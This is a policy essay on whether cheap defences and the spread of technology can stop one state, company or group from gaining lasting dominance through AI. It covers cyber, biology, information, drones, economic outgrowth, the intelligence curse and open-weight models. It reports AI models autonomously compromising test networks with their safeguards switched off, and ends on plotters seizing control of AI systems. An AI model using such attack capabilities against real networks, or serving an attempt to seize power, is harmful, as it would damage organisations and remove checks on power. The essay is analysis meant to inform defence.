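The attacker's goal also matters. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance, including the cost of attacks, the damage they do and the power to coerce, and concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably less useful than finding ways to help defence. For lock-in, the power to coerce matters most, because a gang can do a lot of damage by robbing a thousand companies without ruling anyone.

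### Cyber: codes, proofs and patches

Encryption is the closest thing to a complete defence. A common standard uses 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Encryption costs the user almost nothing, and guessing the key is as hopeless for a great power as for a thief. However, nobody has proved that the codes in common use are unbreakable. A large enough quantum computer would defeat several of the methods devices use to agree on keys, and in 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements.

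Spies usually bypass encryption. Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, takes over a phone and reads messages after the phone has decrypted them. Each attack costs money and risks revealing the software flaw it depends on, so governments have had to choose their targets. If AI made these attacks cheap, a government could watch far more people without breaking any encryption.

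Formal verification could make the devices harder to break into. Engineers describe mathematically what a program should do, then prove that the code does it, with a computer checking each step. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years. Engineers in a later US military programme installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and professional hackers who started with control of one minor program could not reach the flight controls.

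A proof that code is correct holds against any attacker, including a superpower, but only for the code it covers, and only if the chip works as the proof assumes. A phone runs millions of lines of code that nobody has verified. AI systems that write proofs could make verification much less work, though people would still have to specify correctly what the software should do.

Defenders have to find and repair the flaws in all this unverified code, and AI has made finding them much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. It also wrote working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.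 OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each working attack. Many governments and large companies could afford that, whether to repair the flaws or to exploit them.

Repairs take longer. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, says Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of its flaws, and ETV Bharat describes some of the Linux repairs as still in progress, although The Vanguard USA relays a report that the owners had patched all the flaws. Millions of users then have to install each repair. Until they do, the published repair may also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong.

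The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well AI can attack a whole network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation.

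Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to obtain the credentials of the research systems' administrator. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

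The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because more money or human guidance could improve the attack.

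The best-defended targets have held up better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside laboratory Irregular on tests with real software and hardware, gives the model a 39% success rate on hard tasks, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, Elite. Riley reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra finding new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turning them into working attacks.

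Ordinary companies and public offices therefore seem to be in the middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where better tools on both sides help the attacker. Haigh's mostly familiar advice is to take unnecessary systems off the internet, repair flaws within hours, watch for intruders and keep tested backups. These steps should stop many criminals, but a great power can also use spies, skilled staff and years of patient work. A small organisation's best hope is therefore to keep its most important systems few, simple and well protected.

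### Biology: clean air and fast vaccines

An air filter protects against any germ that travels through the air, including one that nobody has identified yet. Engineers often estimate its benefit with the Wells–Riley equation:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−k/Q)

Q is the flow of clean air, and k depends on how many infectious people are in the room, how much virus they breathe out and how long everyone stays. If people in a stuffy room each have a 20% chance of infection, k/Q is about 0.22. Tripling the flow of clean air cuts the chance to about 7%. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, an epidemic shrinks once such measures prevent more than half of infections.

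Air-cleaning equipment can be very cheap. Volunteers build Corsi–Rosenthal boxes, which are four filters taped to a household fan, for about $100. At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues tested more powerful machines on a Covid ward. They found the virus in the air on all five days before the machines ran, on none of the five days while they ran, and on four of the five days afterwards.

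Removing virus from the air of one room may not prevent many infections if people catch it elsewhere. In a randomised trial in Australian care homes, which Shoubridge and colleagues published in 2025, ultraviolet lamps that disinfected the air in shared areas reduced respiratory infections only modestly. Residents also spent time in rooms without the lamps. Disinfecting the air everywhere people share it would cost far more than installing one device.

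Laboratories can give people more time to respond to an outbreak by sequencing the genetic material in sewage to look for a spreading germ before doctors notice it. If infections double every three days, a warning ten days earlier lets the response begin with about a tenth as many cases. But somebody has to act on the warning, and local officials may prefer to hide it. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Several independent laboratories would be harder to silence than one, though a dictatorship could close those on its own territory.

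Vaccines are much more specific. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the first volunteer received a dose about two months later. Testing and production took most of the rest of the year. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every three days, an unchecked virus would spread through the whole world long before then, so filters, masks and isolation would have to slow it first.

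The attacker also has the advantage of choosing the germ. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of someone using an AI model to design a toxin, where even a better model might not easily find a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may widen it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a defender who needs a separate vaccine for each germ may never cover every point of attack, while cleaning the air protects against all airborne germs at once.

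A state could exploit this difference by secretly vaccinating its own population before releasing a virus, then offering the vaccine to countries that submitted. Filters and protective masks would weaken such a threat, though the state could choose a disease that spreads by food or insects. A country without a vaccine factory would still need another country to protect it. The WHO's director-general said in January 2021 that people in at least 49 richer countries had received more than 39 million Covid doses, while one of the poorest countries had given just 25. All three defences look better against accidents, and against small groups of terrorists, who can't vaccinate a whole country in advance.

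### Information: notes and uncensored news

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users add corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the version that Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022, the software predicts each rating as follows:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

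The last term accounts for support from people who like a note because it suits their side. The helpfulness score is what remains, and a note needs a score of about 0.4 to appear. A party or government that recruits thousands of like-minded raters therefore gains less than it would in a simple vote. A patient state could still run fake accounts that express different views.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 posts on X and found that attaching a Community Note cut later reposts by almost half. But a popular post spreads mostly in its first hours, before raters agree on a note. In a 2024 study, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that introducing the notes had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that notes often arrived too late. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024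 US election for which users had written accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes to all users in 74% of cases.

Community Notes costs little to run because volunteers do most of the work, and its code and data are public. But the owner of X can change the rules or remove the system, and a state that controls its own social networks can leave it out. Community Notes is a defence against rumours and some foreign propaganda in a country that already has free speech.

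Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when citizens of a censored country get a way to reach outside sources. In "The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?" (2019), they followed about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing for 18 months. They gave a randomly chosen group free software to get past China's internet censorship. For several months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit foreign sites, such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, through newsletters about blocked news and quizzes with small rewards.

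Nearly half of the students with free access never activated it. Students who activated it spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites unless they had also been encouraged with rewards. Those who had been encouraged kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned more about events the government had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. They passed some knowledge on to their roommates, but too little for a few readers to inform a whole campus.

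The software worked against one of the world's most powerful censors, but many of the students did not want it enough to use it. This is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on wide adoption. The result is also hopeful, because a few months of encouragement created lasting demand. The students attended leading universities, so other people might respond differently, and reading foreign news is far from organising opposition. If more people used the software, the government could block more of it and punish those who distribute it.

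### Physical defence: drones, solar panels and radios

Ukraine's war against Russia is the best evidence that cheap weapons can hold off an expensive force. Small drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet its missiles and explosive boats drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its main base in Crimea. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them at air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20 at most.

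The same raid was also an attack, and Russia attacks with cheap drones too. By most estimates its Shahed-type drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, while a modern Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs about $4 million. No defender can afford that exchange for long. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, which could make full coverage affordable. Defence against drones fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model better than missile defence does, perhaps because a defender can build many cheap interceptors and spread them over the places an enemy might strike.

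Cheap drones have made it much harder for a great power to take and hold land, but Ukraine has also relied on foreign money, intelligence and heavier weapons. Many of its drone parts come from China, which has restricted their export. Drones also can't stop a nuclear threat. A small state can use them to slow a conquest and increase the attacker's losses, but only if others keep supplying it.

Generating energy locally makes it harder for an attacker to coerce a country by cutting off its power. In the spring of 2024, Russian attacks destroyed or disabled about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, much of it in a few large plants. A missile can disable a power station that serves a city, but destroying the solar panels and batteries at thousands of buildings would take thousands of strikes. A home system costs thousands of dollars, produces little on a winter evening and can't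 run a steelworks, but it can keep a phone, a water pump or a clinic's refrigerator working. China makes most of the world's solar panels, but it can't switch off those already installed, as long as the equipment doesn't need instructions from a distant server.

Communications need similar protection, because encryption doesn't help when a government has shut the network down. Iran did this for about a week during the protests of November 2019. Phones can pass messages directly to one another by Bluetooth, and the app Bridgefy offered this service to protesters in Hong Kong. But Martin Albrecht and colleagues (2021) found that an attacker could track its users, read their messages and, with a single malicious message, shut down the whole network. Good encryption can solve the privacy problem, but phones' Bluetooth radios would still have a short range, so such networks work best in a crowd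 and badly across a country.

Satellites solve the problem of distance, but they can make an army's communications depend on one person's decisions. Starlink kept Ukrainian units connected after Russia attacked other networks. In 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

### Who holds the tools

The same question of control arises with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber rating, Critical, because the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a general release but reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. It admitted that the safeguards would at first hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted.

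OpenAI controls access through a programme called Daybreak. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers approved users general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models for more aggressive work, such as testing whether an attack succeeds. In November OpenAI extended early Astra access under Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. It also gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and said the rest would follow over the coming weeks. By default, it accepts their automated requests only from approved networks. ETV Bharat reports that on one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all.

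Access was wider by early December than at Astra's launch, but OpenAI still decided who got it. Other companies have similar arrangements. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic has divided its programme into three levels of access. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Anthropic still keeps Mythos Preview out of general release. Governments also influence who gets access. In June more than 30 professionals from industry and universities signed a letter asking the US administration to free an Anthropic model, partly so that defenders could repair their networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*).

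There is a good case for these limits, because a head start helps defenders if they use it. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender finds eight flaws before the attacker starts, the attacker's first unit of effort yields an expected 0.2 zero days, compared with 0.9 if each side has spent one unit. But the head start may be short. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Some researchers already complain that Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

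The limits protect the public from criminals, but they leave defenders dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. A company could refuse to serve a particular country's hospitals or election officials, or a government could order it to refuse. Anyone who gained control of such a company would have the best tools for attack and could deny others the best tools for defence. OpenAI also uses computing power to repair open-source software for free. This help is much harder to take back, because a user who has installed a repaired browser keeps it even if OpenAI closes his account.

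Independence is a matter of degree, since even a filter or a solar panel needs a manufacturer. The table shows which defences keep working after a supplier or government withdraws its approval and which stop.

| Defence | Where it works best | Does it work without a central actor's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Against mass interception, even by a great power; weaker against a break-in to one phone | Yes, while people can install the software and the network is running |
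| Formally verified software | Against any attacker, for the code the proof covers | Yes, once engineers have published the code and proof |
| AI-assisted patching | Against criminals; partial protection against a great power | Finding flaws with the best models: no. Using a repair already installed: yes |
| Air filters | Against accidents and attacks with any airborne germ | Yes |
| Early detection of epidemics | Against accidents and attacks, if somebody responds | Partly; independent laboratories can do it unless the state closes them |
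| Rapid vaccines | Against known germs, after a delay | Usually no; they need factories, regulators and suppliers |
| Community Notes | Against rumours and propaganda in a free country | No; the platform's owner decides |
| Software for getting past censorship | Against a great power's censors, for people who choose to use it | Partly; it works without the state's consent until the censors block it |
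| Cheap drones | Against invasion, including by a great power | Partly; a state can assemble them but may need foreign parts |
| Local solar power and batteries | Against blackouts and attacks on the grid | Yes, once installed, if they can run without a remote server |
| Phone-to-phone networks | Against a local shutdown, over short distances | Yes, while enough people nearby have the app |
| Satellite internet | Against damage to ground networks or a shutdown | No; the operator can withdraw service |

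## Can one power come to dominate without attacking anyone?

One power could come to dominate the others by growing faster than they do, and defences against attack would not prevent this. A country with clean air, unbreakable codes and plenty of drones could still end up with a thousandth of its neighbour's wealth. The neighbour could then hire away its engineers, buy its companies and set the terms of its trade. The neighbour might also be able to afford an attack that was once far too expensive.

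Buterin's December 2025 essay "Balance of power" takes up this problem, starting with economies of scale. A company or country with twice a rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, because it spreads the fixed costs of factories and research over more output. Its lead then widens every year.

He thinks two things have limited such leads. The first is diseconomies of scale, since big organisations lose effort to internal quarrels, slow communication and distance. The second is *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge, technology and control from leaders to those behind them. Workers take their skills to new employers, companies take apart their competitors' products, and poor countries learn from the rich ones they trade with.

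Buterin believes both checks have weakened. Automation lets a few people run a huge organisation, which removes many of the quarrels and delays. Faster technological progress lets a leader get further ahead before others can copy its technology. Although ideas now spread faster than ever, control over products spreads less. Someone who bought a tractor in 1950 could take it apart, repair it and learn how to build one. Someone who uses a chatbot today sends questions to a distant server and learns almost nothing about how to build the model, and its owner can change it or cut off the service at any time. A company can therefore sell access to its technology worldwide without teaching others how to build it.

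### A simple model of a growing lead

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real economy. Two powers have wealth A and B, with A ahead. In one year:

growth of A = g·A^(1+e)

growth of B = g·B^(1+e) + d·(A − B)

Here g is a basic growth rate, e is the strength of economies of scale, and d is the share of the gap that B closes each year by copying A. If e is zero, A and B would grow at the same percentage rate without copying. If e is negative, being larger lowers that rate, so the lead shrinks even without copying.

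Suppose that A = 2, B = 1, g = 0.05 and e = 0.263, and that there is no diffusion. A grows by 6% to 2.12 and B grows by 5% to 1.05, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to about 2.02. The ratio shrinks only if copying adds more to B's growth rate than economies of scale add to A's:

d·(A/B − 1) > g·(A^e − B^e)

With these numbers, d must exceed about 1% for the gap to close. If both powers are ten times larger, A's own growth rate is 11% and B's is about 9.2%, so d must exceed about 1.8%. A diffusion rate between about 1% and 1.8% would therefore close the gap at the original size but not at the larger one.

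A wider lead also gives B more to copy, which partly makes up for this. With d fixed at 1.5%, B catches up completely while both are small. The two forces balance when A is about three times as rich as B once B's wealth reaches 10, and about eleven times as rich once it reaches 100. Because this limit on A's lead keeps rising, a policy meant to preserve a balance of power would have to spread technology faster as the economy grew.

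The model's weak point is e. Any positive value makes growth accelerate without end, and with these numbers A would become infinitely rich in about 63 years if nothing slowed it down. Large countries also have not generally grown faster than small ones. Denmark and Singapore became rich despite being small, partly because trade gave their companies a world market. Anyone making this argument has to explain why scale would start to matter much more than it has so far.

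### Whether one country could outgrow the world

AI might be that reason, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay presented as speculative and tentative. Countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years, and at equal growth rates their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output in turn. Growth then becomes *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, and the biggest economy gets further ahead of the others. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. For one country to end up with nearly all the world's output, output would have to double at least every couple of years.

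Trade makes it harder for one country to dominate by outgrowing the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone gained the technology at once, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to dominate this way.

Forethought thinks a leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that the United States would reach about 70% if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. The precedent is weak, because by most estimates Britain alone never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, and growing from 1% to 8% is far easier than overtaking everyone else combined. However, the United States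 and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. If the leader cut off trade suddenly, output might fall to a third of its former level everywhere. Forethought argues that a leader with more than half of world output could accept that loss, because its share would be unchanged and very fast growth would soon make up for it. The leader might instead separate its economy from the others gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

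Forethought treats diffusion as a much more serious obstacle. Followers can copy technology that leaders had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI published a graph of results when it announced its reasoning model o1, and even that helped others build something similar. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

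The leader's companies would also spread the technology by selling it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by having their AI systems direct production abroad. An AI might show workers in Germany how to build robots on German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that its companies badly wanted to make, and foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers instead.

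Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the government might also make the effort, since it could overrule companies that wanted to sell abroad.

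Members of such a bloc would have reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government can prevent a breakaway by force. The single-country case is more worrying for lock-in, because the dominant power would then be one state that no group could leave.

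A comment under the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* challenges the reliance on diffusion. If AI systems did all the sensitive research, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could infiltrate the team. The commenter believes that even a small nation with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good reason not to rely on past rates of copying. But software is only part of an economy. If AI progress slowed once the easy discoveries ran out, followers could reach nearly the same level while the leader was still building factories, and the advantage of secrecy would fade.

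A country that outgrows all others could still lose its lead. Once it reached the limits of technology, it would stop pulling away and the rest could catch up. Forethought sees a possible exception in space, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. It is unclear whether it could claim more than its share of output, since other countries would see what was at stake.

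Forethought thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Before rivals caught up, it would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined, who hold about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and its machines doubled every month, it could reach $512 trillion in nine months. But Forethought estimates that capital would at first double about once a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note to the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software came first. The company's government would have strong reasons to stop it throughout.

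The analysis leaves out military responses. A country that falls behind economically may still have nuclear weapons, and even 99% of world output does not give the leader control over a state that can destroy its cities. Economic growth could provide the means to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but the leader would have to find a way to use them.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

A power that can grow without foreign workers can also grow without its own. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. When a government taxes its citizens' earnings, it benefits if they are educated, healthy and free to start businesses. If AI does the work instead, schools and hospitals stop paying for themselves. Drago and Laine call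 this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

The Intelligence Curse bases its argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by these resources has little financial reason to invest in its people. The paper suggests watching where states get their revenue. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as much as these two countries depend on oil, the same curse would be developing.

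However, oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to only 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how much the rulers feared revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over.

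A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still share wealth if he fears they will revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI would also weaken this motive by making revolt much harder. They add that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

Norway escaped the curse in a different way. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse, and that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

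Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether rulers can collect the money without anyone's cooperation. A government could fairly easily tax an AI company whose data centres are on its territory, so the comparison with oil after 1970 seems apt.

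The analogy works better as a warning than as a prediction, because oil states still need soldiers, clerks and engineers, so none of them shows what happens when a ruler needs nobody. Citizens who still have the vote when AI takes over their work could insist on a share of the income from AI, as Norwegians did with oil. Drago and Laine fear that competition would prevent this, because a country that spent its AI revenue on an income for everyone could fall behind countries that reinvested it. A power that had already outgrown the rest would face the least pressure of this kind and could easily afford to share its revenue, but nobody could force it to.

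### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the best current test of Buterin's worry about control. Once a company releases one, nobody can take it back from the people who have downloaded it, and they can study it, alter it and run it privately.

*Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, collects estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch combines many tests into one index and measures how long the best open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns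 for open software. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

The lag is longer in cyber attack and defence. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for such work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier. In July AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests.

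Lags this short are evidence that control still spreads, but published scores may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones that developers could not prepare for. It found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

A lead of a fixed number of months also gives a larger advantage when the leader speeds up. Mozilla estimates that a 4.4-month lead lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, because the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that length doubled every month, the same lead would let them handle tasks about 21 times as long.

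Leaders can lengthen the lag on purpose. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies have relied on *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, though several of those companies deny it. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. The US government has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that these measures could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. That is a forecast, but such measures are one way a government and a few companies could slow diffusion, as Forethought's argument requires.

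Companies also choose whether to release their models. A company that trails may publish its model to win users or weaken the leader's market power, but once it leads, it has more to gain by keeping the model closed. Open-weight models therefore help preserve a balance of power only while a developer close to the lead keeps publishing them. They also give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them.

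### Why a copy is not enough

A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's model would still not be the leader's equal. A model is a large file of numbers that does no work until a computer runs it. Suppose the leader has a million AI chips, a follower has ten thousand, and both run the same model. The leader can run a hundred times as many copies to do research or write software. It can also use spare chips to train the next model.

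*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, treats the total work that AI can do as the product of the models' quality, their efficiency and the computing power available to run them. An open-weight release shares improvements in quality and efficiency but not the computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want democratic countries to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply among themselves, and to keep the best AI available to many parties within and across countries.

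Computing power matters less for reaching a given level of ability than for running a model on a large scale. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, slightly above the 147.4 of Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released the previous July. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation to train, though its figure for Grok is speculative. Followers can evidently match last year's best model with much less computation. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models within a year.

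A copy of an open-weights AI on a home computer can help someone read a contract, check a government's claims or repair a program, and these tasks may need only one good copy. But in weapons design, drug research and manufacturing, more copies bring more results, so a country with a few thousand chips would still fall behind one with millions. In the model above, open weights raise d but leave much of the leader's advantage of scale.

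### Making leaders share

Buterin proposes countering weak diffusion with policies that force technology to spread. He points to the European Union's rule that phones and many other devices must use the same charging socket, to China's demands that foreign companies share technology, and to bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests a tax on proprietary products that would fall to zero for makers who shared the technology with everyone. The aim is to let technological leaders profit from their inventions without being able to keep everyone else dependent on them.

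Interoperability mandates, which require one company's product to work with another's, mainly make it easier for customers to switch. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 obliges the largest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller ones that ask. A user can then change services without losing her contacts. Such a rule weakens a company's hold on its customers, but a competitor would still need data centres and the know-how to build advanced chips.

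Countries that lack a technology can sometimes get its owners to share it. For years China let foreign carmakers build cars there only in partnership with Chinese companies, and it bought high-speed trains on condition that the makers shared their designs. Chinese companies later sold their own trains abroad. This worked because foreign companies wanted access to a huge market, and a small country has much less to bargain with. During the Covid pandemic, the makers of the leading vaccines declined to share their methods through a pool the WHO had set up. Afrigen, a South African company, reproduced Moderna's vaccine from public information in early 2022, more than a year after people in rich countries had begun to receive the original.

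Afrigen's work is close to what the writer Cory Doctorow calls *adversarial interoperability*, which means making something that works with an existing product without its maker's permission. Examples include cheap ink cartridges for another company's printer and independent repair shops. Buterin likes the approach because internet companies extract much of their money by controlling what users see on their screens, so an independent app for the same social network could remove the advertisements and change what users see first. The approach doesn't need a regulator, but it only works if outsiders can reach the product. An AI company can keep its model on its own servers and let outsiders see only the answers. Distillation is the nearest equivalent for AI, and the leading AI companies are already learning to block it.

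| Remedy | What it spreads | What it leaves with the leader | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability mandate | Users' freedom to switch | Know-how, factories and computing power | A regulator the leader cannot ignore |
| Technology transfer | Know-how | Its existing scale, and newer technology that it withholds | A government with a market or money the leader wants |
| Adversarial interoperability | Control over how people use a product | Anything that stays on the company's servers | Independent developers, if the law allows them |
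| Open-weight models | The model and the ability to alter it | Computing power, and later models that it keeps closed | A developer near the front that is willing to publish |

The mandates also need an enforcer stronger than the company they restrain, and even strong governments struggle to enforce such rules. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned most contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, but a federal court in Texas threw out the ban before it took effect. The EU risks American tariffs when it enforces its digital rules against American companies. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, and one strong enough to make them hand over their best technology would have the kind of power Caplan warns about. Mandates therefore work best early, while the leader still depends on other people's courts, customers and suppliers.

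Countries that are behind can pool chips, publish their research and buy from each other without the leader's consent, as the other three quarters of the world economy do in Forethought's example. But the example assumes that they all have the technology already. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would try to cut off their chip supply before they could pool it.

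## How could a seizure of power from inside a state or company be prevented?

The best protection against a seizure of power from inside a state or company is to prevent any one person from controlling its AI systems and to let independent people check whom those systems obey. Air filters, encryption and drones help little, because the plotters already have authority over the army, the government or the best AI.

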